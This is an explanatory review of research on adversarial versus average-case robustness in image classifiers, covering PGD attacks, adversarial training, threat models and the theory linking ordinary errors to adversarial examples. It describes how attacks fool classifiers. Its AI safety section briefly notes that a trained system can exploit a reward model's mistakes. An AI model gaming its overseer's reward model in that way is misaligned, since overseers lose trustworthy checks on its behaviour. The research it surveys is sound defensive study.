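# Worst-case and average-case robustness in image classifiers: which should research put first?

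## What is being compared and how the dispute began

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called weights. A training algorithm runs the network on thousands of labelled pictures, the training images, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that rises as the network's score for the correct label falls. Researchers then count how often the network is right on test images, which were not used in training.

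That count measures performance on ordinary pictures. Anyone putting a classifier in a car or a face-recognition gate also needs to know how it performs when the pictures change. The change may be accidental, like blur or bad weather, or someone may have deliberately searched for it. Robustness means staying accurate under such changes, and since 2018 researchers have disagreed about which kind of robustness to work on first.

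### CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Much of the evidence comes from two collections of very small images. One is CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes as 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The training set has 50,000 images and the test set has 10,000, with 1,000 from each class. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, CIFAR-10's makers wanted it in 2009 to evaluate generative models, and it became a classification benchmark later.

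*Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Netzer, Wang and colleagues, 2011) introduced the Street View House Numbers (SVHN) dataset. The team cut single digits out of Google's street-level photographs and paid online workers to transcribe them. The dataset has 73,257 training digits, 26,032 test digits and 531,131 somewhat easier extra digits. The team wanted a harder test than MNIST, an older set of handwritten digits that off-the-shelf methods had more or less solved. Their best model in 2011 reached 90.6% accuracy, against an estimated 98% for people. Google also ran their recognition system on its Street View images, where one misread digit gives the wrong house number.

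Robustness researchers use both sets mainly because they require little compute. The experiments below need many passes over every image, which is manageable at 32 by 32 pixels. The small image size also means that a result on CIFAR-10 needs some further argument before we can conclude much from it about a car's camera.

### Average-case and worst-case risk

Write x for an image, y for its correct label and L(x, y) for the loss. Average-case risk is the expected loss over images from the same source as the training images:

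average-case risk = E[ L(x, y) ]

For the worst case, one first has to fix a set S of allowed changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then put the largest loss within that set inside the expectation:

worst-case risk = E[ max over δ in S of L(x + δ, y) ]

The expectation is still there. "Worst case" refers to the change made to each image, and the risk remains an average over images.

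The limit on the change is called the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10 it is usually 8/255 of the brightness range for each pixel value, so a value of 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 may move anywhere between 92 and 108. Papers call the set of images within this limit an L-infinity norm ball. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these values, one for each of three colours in every pixel. With 17 options for each value, there are about 10 to the power of 3,780 allowed variants, far too many to check one by one.

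If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, each accuracy is 1 minus the corresponding risk. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model labels correctly. Worst-case accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly under every allowed change.

Suppose a model classifies nine of ten test images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. For five of those nine, a search of the allowed changes finds at least one that flips the label. The other four stay correct under every allowed change, so worst-case accuracy is 40%. The tenth image also counts as a worst-case error, because the allowed changes include making no change.

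Suppose also that only one in a thousand allowed changes causes an error on each of the five fragile images, and that the classifier always misclassifies the tenth image. Accuracy under random changes would then be 89.95%. The probability that a prediction stays correct under a random change within the budget is called probabilistic robustness, and here it is 99.9% for each fragile image. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) propose training for that quantity, arguing that a few rare changes cause most of the trouble and that guarding against every one of them is too conservative.

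By definition, worst-case accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the allowed changes include no change at all. It also cannot exceed accuracy under any other source of changes within the allowed set, whether that source is a malicious person or a noisy sensor. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made the second point for random noise, stating that the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the expected loss under noise of the same size.

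The floor is probably the best formal reason to care about the worst case, but it holds only within S. Fog, a rotated camera or a different street can change pixel values by far more than 8 levels, and then a worst-case accuracy of 40% guarantees nothing. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, stressed that researchers usually estimate worst-case accuracy by running particular attacks, and an attack can fail to find an error that exists. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, which makes it a weak floor.

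### How an attack works, and how to train against it

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It assumes that the attacker knows the weights, which is one entry in a threat model, the statement of what an attacker wants, knows and is able to do. Given an image of a ship, the attacker starts from a random point inside the budget and computes the gradient of the loss, which shows for each of the 3,072 values whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. Every value then moves one fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, and the attacker pulls back any value that has left the budget or the valid brightness range. In symbols, with step size α:

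next image = clip( current image + α · sign(gradient of L) )

For example, suppose one value in the original image is 100 and the random start moves it to 103. If the step is 2 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 105, 107 and then 109, which is outside the budget, so the attack brings it back to 108. The attack updates all the other values in the same way at the same time, and after some number of rounds the attacker checks whether the label has changed.

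Adversarial training uses this attack during training. For each batch of training images, the algorithm runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. Mądry and colleagues justify the update with Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at the worst change gives a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. They admit that the theorem's assumptions don't strictly hold for their networks, and rely on the fact that the loss falls in practice.

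Their CIFAR-10 run used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, so each weight update took roughly eight times as much computation as in ordinary training. The adversarially trained network had 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the same kind of network trained ordinarily. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% under the seven-step attack and to 45.8% when the attack ran for twenty steps. Network size also mattered a good deal. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task sometimes gave every image the same label after adversarial training.

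The drop from 50.0% to 45.8% shows how much measured accuracy depends on the attack. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, had already warned that stopping a weak attack does not show that a defence will stop others. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack to try to remove the attacker's skill from the measurement. Plain PGD uses a fixed step size, and the gradient of its usual loss can be almost zero when the network is very confident, so the attack stalls and the defence looks strong. AutoAttack runs two versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes and use different losses, a third attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and a fourth that searches at random without gradients. It counts an image as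 misclassified if any of the four succeeds, and it needs no tuning for each defence. On one CIFAR-10 defence, accuracy was 89.48% under the first PGD version and 0% under the second. The defence's own paper had reported 31.4%. The correction was much smaller for the public CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

### Corruptions and natural shifts

Images can differ from the training set in simple ways that fall between the untouched test image and the worst allowed change. These differences come under the broad term distribution shift, which means any systematic difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is later given.

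A corruption is an artificial, non-adversarial degradation of an existing test image, such as added noise, blur or fog. CIFAR-10-C, for example, is a set of degraded copies of the CIFAR-10 test images. Each copy keeps the original's correct label, and the experimenter can adjust the severity. A natural shift comes from collecting new real images, as with CIFAR-10.1, a fresh test set for the same ten classes. Nobody chooses the differences in a natural shift, several usually occur at once, and there is no original to compare each image with. Fog that a program adds to a photograph is a corruption, while a new set of photographs taken on a foggy day is a natural shift. Researchers test both by measuring ordinary accuracy on the changed images, without searching for the worst one.

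Papers classify image changes differently. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) counts lighting and weather as distribution shift but puts blur and pixelation from damaged sensors in a separate category. The distinction that matters for the dispute is whether anyone searches for the most harmful change.

### From a curiosity to a quarrel over priorities

In 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make networks mislabel practically any image by searching for a tiny change to it. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Battista Biggio and colleagues had published gradient-based attacks earlier the same year. The finding was odd because random changes did much less harm. For one small digit-reading network, searched-for changes averaging 0.058 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 reduced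 accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), describes this geometrically. In most random directions the boundary between two labels is far from a typical image, but there is nearly always some direction in which it is very close.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that a simple weighted sum could explain why small, deliberately chosen changes fool image classifiers. If a model adds up n pixel values with weights of typical size m, an attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by about εmn. Random moves of the same size mostly cancel, so they shift it by only about εm√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the attacker's change shifts the total about 55 times as much as a random one. Real networks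 aren't weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the explanation to apply, and their fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient step, fooled real networks reliably.

They also trained on such examples. On MNIST, this reduced errors under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9% and clean errors from 0.94% to 0.84%. There was no reason for dispute while one method improved both numbers. That changed with the CIFAR-10 result of Mądry and colleagues, where protection against a much stronger attack came with a loss of about eight points of clean accuracy.

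The objections of 2018 came from inside the field. That June, in a written summary of a keynote lecture, Goodfellow, who had helped to start the field, called the norm ball a "toy game". He said the small budget was meant to solve a labelling problem, not to model what attackers do. If the change is small enough, the altered image keeps the original's label and nobody has to pay someone to check it. He had hoped that defences that worked inside the ball would also work outside it, but the best defences came from optimising directly for the ball, and they failed when the attacker switched to another kind of change. A month later Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained that most defence papers did not relate to any specific security concern.

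Goodfellow also compared an undefended classifier with a defended one on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and estimated that the defended model was the better choice only if at least 7.1% of inputs were attacks. The same calculation with the CIFAR-10 figures above gives about 15%, if the ordinary network misclassifies every attacked image. Both estimates hold only if all errors are equally harmful and attackers don't prefer weak targets. Any attack that lowers the defended model's score raises the threshold.

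Those who put the worst case first can answer that a low average error rate does little for security because, as Goodfellow himself pointed out, an attacker needs only one misclassified input and can send it repeatedly. Mądry and colleagues grant that the set of image changes they consider is narrow, but call robustness to it a "stepping stone" towards fully resistant models. Goodfellow and colleagues compared networks to a Potemkin village because they perform well on natural data but fail on inputs very close to it. On that view, the worst case is also useful as a diagnostic, because it exposes a failure to learn the concept even if nobody ever attacks.

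The case for putting ordinary accuracy and simple shifts first is that classifiers already fail without an attacker. Goodfellow photographed an apple in a mesh bag with his phone, and a state-of-the-art model tagged it only as "material". If a classifier fails on everyday pictures, it seems unwise to give up clean accuracy to resist attacks that may never come. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues for moving from norm-bounded changes to models of natural variation, and reports gains of up to 20 to 30 points over adversarially robust classifiers under difficult natural conditions. But its method still trains against the worst natural variation, so the worst-case and average-case camps overlap.

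In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Gilmer, Ford and colleagues (2019) reject the choice between worst-case and average-case robustness. They hold that errors on randomly corrupted images and errors under attack are "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon", so progress on one should bring progress on the other. They also suggest that defence papers report accuracy under plain noise, which is far easier to measure than worst-case accuracy. If they are right, a defence that leaves accuracy under noise unchanged should arouse suspicion.

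## Arguments from what real attackers do

A defence built for security should stop things that attackers want to do and can do. Gilmer and colleagues based their 2018 complaint on well over fifty defence papers with much the same rules. Under these rules, the attacker receives a random image from the same source as the test set and may change it only within a small perturbation budget.

### Five kinds of attacker

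Gilmer and colleagues described which inputs the attacker is free to submit, rather than setting a budget. They distinguished five cases, listed here from least to most freedom.

| Attacker's freedom | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image, with changes that no person could notice | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image, with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
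| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | A banned visitor in disguise, passing guards and a face-recognition camera |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Image spam, or malware that still has to run |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

A small perturbation budget is a poor model even of attacks that people can't notice, which are the kind it fits best. Moving a whole photograph one pixel to the left is hard to notice, yet for most images it is a large change by the usual measures. The bigger problem is that Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product that someone would have to attack invisibly. Viewers of a pirated boxing match, for example, want the pirate to succeed and will put up with a cropped picture. The researchers concede that a subtle attack is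 easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one, or start from a different image.

This is a good argument against small budgets but a much weaker one against studying the worst case, because spammers and pirates also search for whatever gets through. In one of the paper's own experiments, for example, Gilmer and colleagues attacked the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within its budget. They changed only the background pixels, with no limit on how much. The digits stayed readable, but accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which didn't require knowing the model's weights, drew a line across the digit at a random angle and took a median of six tries to produce an error.

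Even so, much of what they recommend is average-case work. Nobody can list every change that preserves an image's content, so they suggest training a model on some families of changes and testing it on others. A model that fails on randomly placed lines will also fail against someone who places the lines carefully. They also consider such tests more reliable than searching for worst-case inputs. Other researchers had by then shown that 18 published defences were weaker than their inventors had reported, in each case because the inventors had not searched well enough for images that fooled the model.

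It also matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. In the usual setup, the defender commits to one model, which then has to withstand every later attack. Operators of email filters, however, can collect the latest spam and retrain. If the attacker has to move first, the defender can learn to recognise the inputs that any fixed method of attack produces.

### The stop sign

In perhaps the most common story in the defence papers, an attacker makes tiny changes to a stop sign, and a self-driving car misreads it and crashes. Gilmer and colleagues asked why anyone who wanted that crash would limit themselves to tiny changes when they could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle, whereas a subtle pattern takes expertise and may fail on the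 car's actual system. Signs also blow down in the wind, and some junctions lack a sign they should have, so the car's designers have to deal with missing signs whether or not anyone attacks.

Other attack scenarios were no more convincing. A driver who wants to avoid speeding fines could use a retractable cover or reflective spray on the licence plate, whereas an adversarial pattern would at best send the photograph to a human reviewer. Someone impersonating another person at a guarded checkpoint needs a disguise that fools the guard as well as the camera.

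The argument works for the stop sign because the attacker has an easier option that avoids the classifier. It does not carry over to copyright or spam filters, where the attacker's whole aim is to cause a labelling error. An attack that nobody notices also has some value, since a road crew will put a fallen sign back up but may leave an odd sticker alone for months. These examples are plausible, but field data is needed to show how often attackers do such things. The examples do show that a defence paper needs to name a system and an attacker before it can claim to improve security.

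### Attacking with ordinary images

The simplest attack Gilmer and colleagues describe is the test-set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Any model with less than 100% clean accuracy is vulnerable to it. Their real example is "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. Users with no evident expertise fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, and posted the results on Twitter.

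Many defences lower clean accuracy. Gilmer and colleagues cited eleven papers where this had happened and pointed out that the defended models were easier to fool with this attack than undefended ones. They concluded that, in general, one should assume that a defence which raises test error makes the system less secure. In support, they mention a proof that, for one artificial dataset, even a very small test error implies that most inputs are close to a misclassified one.

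If a model misclassifies a share r of ordinary images, an attacker who submits such images until one is misclassified needs 1/r tries on average. For the CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues, this is about 21 tries after ordinary training and about 8 after adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore makes this attack easier, but most attackers who can make 8 tries can also make 21. The difference would matter on a site that bans users after their first forbidden upload.

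The rule also assumes that an attacker can use any image that the classifier misreads. Someone who wants to post a particular photograph cannot replace it with another that the filter misreads, so they have to alter it. In that case, the adversarially trained network may be safer despite its higher test error. The rule therefore seems too strong as a default, although it rightly requires a justification for a loss of clean accuracy.

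### Goodfellow's dissent and the break-even point

Gilmer and colleagues also suggested that a classifier with errors in a larger volume of the input space should be easier to attack. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed in a separate subsection. His counterexample was the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack he had helped to invent. The images it can produce take up zero volume in the input space, but they are very likely to cause errors in most undefended models, and anyone who knows a model's weights can compute them. In his view, security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared by many models.

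He also objected to treating the ordinary test set as a picture of real use. Assuming that attackers are never present is too optimistic in most cases, and assuming that they are always present is too pessimistic. He proposed estimating how often they are present and choosing the model accordingly. If p is the share of inputs that come from attackers, then

overall accuracy = (1 − p) · clean accuracy + p · accuracy under attack

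Suppose that a defence costs C points of clean accuracy and gains G points under attack. The defended model has the higher overall accuracy when p · G is larger than (1 − p) · C, which rearranges to

p > C / (C + G)

Goodfellow's threshold of 7.1% comes from a defence that Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) tested on ImageNet in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Logits are the raw scores that a network gives to each label. Their method adds a penalty to adversarial training when the logits for an image differ from those for its attacked version. Accuracy under attack was 27.9%, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network, so G is 27.2 points. Clean accuracy fell slightly, to 72%. They don't state what it fell from, but a threshold of 7.1% implies that C was about 2.1 points.

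Kannan and colleagues ran their attacks for at most ten steps, and each attack had to push the image towards a particular wrong label, which is harder than causing any error. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran the same kind of attack for up to 1,000 steps, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. If G is at most 0.6 points, the threshold rises from 7.1% to about 78%. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that their own figures came from different, unreleased models. The 27.9% figure has therefore not been directly refuted, but the 7.1% threshold is too unreliable to plan a defence around.

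The formula can also compare two defences. On SVHN, Kannan and colleagues reported 96.9% clean accuracy and 44.4% under attack for their version of adversarial training, and 96.2% and 46.9% with logit pairing added. Logit pairing therefore lowers clean accuracy by 0.7 points and raises accuracy under attack by 2.5, so it improves overall accuracy only if attackers supply more than 22% of the images. This threshold also depends on results from a ten-step attack.

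The assumption that all errors do equal harm matters even more. If an error under attack does w times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold becomes C / (C + wG). When w is 100, the threshold falls from 7.1% to below 0.1%. For a bank or a border gate, the order of priorities may therefore depend more on w, which benchmarks don't measure, than on any accuracy figure.

### Attackers who repeat themselves

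The break-even formula assumes that every attacked image starts from a fresh random one. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, dropped that assumption and worked out what an attacker gains by repeating one error. If the classifier always gives the same answer to the same image and the attacker makes m submissions in total, the error rate is roughly

error rate under attack = (m − 1/r) / m

Goodfellow's example is a CIFAR-10 classifier with 98% clean accuracy that receives 10,000 submissions from an attacker. The attacker needs about 50 tries to find an image the classifier gets wrong, then resubmits it 9,950 times, for an error rate of about 99.5%. To keep the error rate under this attack to 5%, the classifier's error rate on clean images would have to be about 0.01%, or one mistake in the CIFAR-10 test set. Goodfellow thinks this is impossible for many tasks because some images are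 too ambiguous for any classifier to reach that accuracy.

This counts against both camps. Adversarial training doesn't lower r and often raises it, while better ordinary accuracy lowers r by far too little. Guessing randomly among likely labels is only a partial remedy. With two labels, if the wrong one is more likely for even one image, the attacker can submit that image and succeed more than half the time.

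Goodfellow instead proposes a model that keeps changing after release. His toy version is a classifier that remembers every image it has seen and declines to answer when one comes back, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting one. He acknowledges that a little added noise makes a repeated image look new, that two honest users may submit the same email, and that an attacker with a copy of the model can collect thousands of different misclassified images in advance.

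How much protection a low error rate gives depends on whether attackers can practise. At a guarded entrance, each failed disguise risks an arrest, so a low error rate on attacked images deters attackers. But a forger of political images can upload many fakes from anonymous accounts until one gets past the detector, then spread that one widely. Even 99% accuracy on random fakes would do little to prevent this.

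### The exchange in *Distill*

Some researchers study small changes for reasons other than security. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced adversarial examples to what they call non-robust features, patterns in the data that predict the label well but are brittle and make no sense to people. A classifier trained only for accuracy tends to use these features because they help it predict the label, and an attacker can then alter them without changing anything a person would notice.

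The online journal *Distill* published a discussion of the paper that August. Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks replied that the finding was a special case of a problem already familiar from work on distribution shift, where models rely on superficial correlations that fail when conditions change. They pointed to a model that reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet using only fine detail that looks plain grey to a person. They argued that adversarial training just moves a model's reliance to other superficial patterns. In one experiment, it cut accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. They wanted researchers to stop fixating on small gradient-based changes and build harder and more varied test sets.

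In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the MIT team agreed with commenters that small norm-bounded changes are a tiny part of what models should withstand. But it said its subject was whether models use the same patterns people do, and that further kinds of useful but incomprehensible patterns would only strengthen its thesis. It also disputed that the point was already familiar, since most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a flaw that would disappear as models improved.

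By the end, the two sides agreed that the usual tests are narrow, but their remaining disagreement matters a good deal for research priorities. If brittle patterns do help on ordinary images, a model can gain clean accuracy by using more of them and may become no harder to attack. Researchers who put ordinary accuracy first can expect robustness to follow only if Ilyas and colleagues are wrong about this, or if test sets are varied enough to make those patterns useless. Gilmer and Hendrycks were asking for such test sets.

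### A contest with no perturbation budget

Some of the same people had already tried to design a better test. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest that kept the worst-case standard but dropped the perturbation budget. Goodfellow was among the organisers. A classifier had to tell birds from bicycles, and an attacker could submit any image that was clearly one or the other. At least three human judges had to agree on the label. According to Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, one image that the judges unanimously labelled a bicycle and the model confidently called a bird was enough to break the model.

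As a compromise, the defender's model could decline to answer, even on every image an attacker sent. To stop it from declining everything, the organisers required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images. An entry also had to withstand every successful attack from earlier rounds, process at least one image a minute on a standard graphics processor, and come with readable code. Attackers would get the code and the weights. The first defence to last 90 days would win half of the prize money, and the other half would go to attackers.

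A warm-up with fixed attacks came first. Two of the attacks searched for small pixel changes, and one tried rotations and shifts. The contest's code page, also titled *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists the scores, with each model allowed to skip the fifth of the images on which it was least confident. An ordinary network trained on ImageNet got 100% on clean images, 99.2% on common corruptions and 92.2% under the worst rotations and shifts, but only 1.6% and 4.0% under the two pixel attacks. On this easy task, a network that was nearly perfect under common corruptions had almost no protection against a search for small pixel changes. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% on every test.

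That is less impressive than it sounds, because the attacks were fixed and known in advance. Brown and colleagues had built a worthless defence that stopped both pixel attacks. It added random noise to the image and reported only a yes or no for each label, so the attacks had no gradual change in score to follow. The open phase was meant to expose such tricks.

The contest seems never to have started. Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, an entry in a catalogue of open-source projects, includes an April 2020 status note in which the organisers say they are checking the December result and preparing to launch. Good First Issue's *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, a similar listing, dates the last code change to 17 September 2020. In late 2025 the contest's page still promised a launch. This was the best-designed attempt to settle the argument, but it produced scores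 only for the part its designers trusted least.

### Arguments from AI safety

Some AI safety researchers worry that AI systems, and not only people, will find weaknesses in other AI systems. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, made this case in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many plans for keeping a powerful system under control use a second system to train or check it. This is often a reward model, a network that scores the main system's outputs during training. Training pushes the main system towards high scores, which can lead it to find outputs that the reward model wrongly rates as good, even if no one intends an attack.

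The worry would fade if helpers became robust simply by becoming more capable. FAR.AI's main evidence against this comes from the board game Go. Its researchers trained an opponent that won 97% of its games against KataGo, a program that plays better than any human, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Go should have been a hard case, since the whole purpose of a Go program is to withstand an opponent. The FAR.AI team put the chance of solving worst-case robustness before AI transforms society at 20%, with 45% for solving it afterwards and 35% for never. The team presents these numbers as subjective and grants that greater capability often improves robustness. Pre-training on more data, for instance, makes image classifiers harder to attack.

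People who keep rating a system's outputs during training can also catch many of the helper's mistakes. The helper then has to be accurate only on the kinds of output the main system currently produces. A less robust helper needs more human ratings, though how many more is unknown. If people have to correct most of the errors one at a time, the helper saves them little work.

FAR.AI would rather look for control methods that still work when the helper is fallible than do more research on attacked images, because many people already study adversarial robustness and have made only modest progress. Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many published defences, told a safety workshop in 2024 that the field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and "got nowhere".

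One can also argue for studying image classifiers as practice for a larger problem, teaching human values to AI systems. People can recognise a cat but can't write down how they do it, so they teach the machine with labelled examples. It ends up agreeing with them on nearly every image, and the rare disagreements turn up only in a deliberate search. Teaching human values could go wrong in the same way, and if researchers can't fix the smaller problem, that is a bad sign for the larger one. This seems reasonable as a warning, but it is a weaker reason to expect solutions to carry over, because Goodfellow reported that defences built for one kind of image change failed against others.

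John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Goodhart Game*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubted that solving adversarial examples is a useful target. If a model is 99% accurate and an attacker has one that is 99.9% accurate, with unrelated errors, the attacker can look for images on which the two disagree. In about ten cases out of eleven the first model is wrong, and the image works as an attack. He argued that solving adversarial examples is therefore essentially the same as never making an error on any problem. He preferred a benchmark in which a program must pick a good option from unfamiliar ones or decline to act, because there the program does the searching and no one is trying to trick it.

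A commenter, Gurkenglas, objected that this proves too much. A cat detector that labels close-ups of the sun as cats is wrong, but those images are nowhere near any picture someone would start from. John_Maxwell replied that he counts any input an attacker can deliberately use to make the model err. His conclusion more or less follows from that definition, as it does from the test-set attack. It doesn't follow for a fixed perturbation budget, where a model can make some errors and still be stable around every image it gets right. Nor does it follow for a model that may decline to answer, since under the bird-or-bicycle rules a model only had to avoid confident mistakes on clear pictures. His calculation also assumes that the two models' errors are unrelated, but networks trained on similar data often make the same errors.

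## Proofs and tests linking ordinary errors to adversarial examples

The proofs and measurements mostly count against the idea that researchers could ignore attackers, reduce average error, and expect adversarial examples to disappear as the mistakes run out. That idea follows from John_Maxwell's argument, which treats adversarial examples as ordinary mistakes that someone has gone looking for. Lower error on clean images does not by itself remove adversarial examples, though lower error on noisy images tends to move them further from the original images. To move them far enough, the error rate on noisy images would have to fall far below anything researchers have achieved.

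### Two spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), first called "Adversarial Spheres", replaced photographs with a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space. Half of the points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, and half over a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier has to identify which sphere each point lies on. A rule that measured each point's distance from the centre would never make an error.

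The team trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with PGD, moving each altered point back onto its own sphere after every step so that its correct label stayed the same. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. So a typical point was close to an error, even though the network erred on fewer than 1 in 10 million points. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors.

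The paper's theorem explains how errors can be so rare and yet so near. If a model misreads a share m of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

−Φ⁻¹(m) / √n

Here Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 because 1% of the curve lies below −2.33. The theorem gives the limit only up to a constant, but the team plotted this formula as a good approximation. For an error rate of 1%, the formula gives a limit of 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.04 in 3,072.

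The proof uses an older result in geometry, an isoperimetric inequality, to show that a model's errors are as far as possible from everything else when they all lie in one round cap at a pole. But a typical point on a high-dimensional sphere has coordinates of only about 1/√n, so nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator. A cap that holds 1% of the surface therefore has to reach almost to the equator, where most of the points are.

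Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs and found that the nearest errors were about as far from a typical point as the theorem allows. So on this dataset, the only way to push errors farther away is to make fewer of them. Roughly doubling the distance, from 0.10 to 0.21, means cutting the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000.

Training for a low average error can also leave a network badly wrong in the worst case. The team tried a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with 500 axes. It makes no errors if every axis is between 1 and 1.3 long. With a constant supply of new training points, the network learned all 500 axes correctly and had no adversarial examples. With only a million training points, it got 325 axes wrong. Its estimated error rate was still only about 10⁻²⁰ because the errors in the axes cancel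 out on a typical point, but an attacker can choose a point where they don't. The team also started one network from a perfect solution and kept training it. The average loss kept falling, but the worst-case loss rose and adversarial examples appeared.

A robust classifier for the two spheres is possible. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method based on distances between data points that produces one, where common methods fail. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 forum essay, contrasts the spheres result with the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which networks are almost too good at finding predictive patterns. On the spheres, training seems too crude, because the network gets nearly every answer right without learning that every point has one of two lengths, a rule a person would soon notice.

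### Whether photographs behave like spheres

The theorem assumes that data vary equally in all directions, but images don't. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues checked this on MNIST's handwritten digits, which vary much more in some directions than in others. They constructed a region that contains 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the rest. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. These errors were about five times closer than they had to be at that error rate, so the error rate alone can't explain how close they were.

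Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this check into a general method. They start from a theorem that holds for any data:

worst-case error ≥ h(m, ε)

Here m is the ordinary error rate and ε is the perturbation budget. Each region that contains at least a share m of the images has some share of all images within ε of it, and h is the smallest such share. If h is close to 1 even for a small budget, the data are "concentrated" and no imperfect classifier can be robust. Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated h from real images and found that, in most settings, trained models were much less robust than this limit allows.

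Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found ways to place a classifier's errors so that fewer images lie close to them. On CIFAR-10 with the usual budget of 8/255, they calculated that an imperfect classifier could still have a worst-case accuracy above 93%, compared with an earlier estimate of about 82%. Both figures show only that a suitable region for the errors exists, and training a network to keep its errors there may be much harder or even impossible. The region can also be anywhere, regardless of what the images show, and *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that a useful limit has to take the labels into account.

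This weakens the claim that research must fix clean errors first. A few percent of clean errors do not make adversarial examples inevitable in a CIFAR-10 model, so work on the worst case can succeed before the clean errors are gone. Removing the clean errors might also leave most adversarial examples in place.

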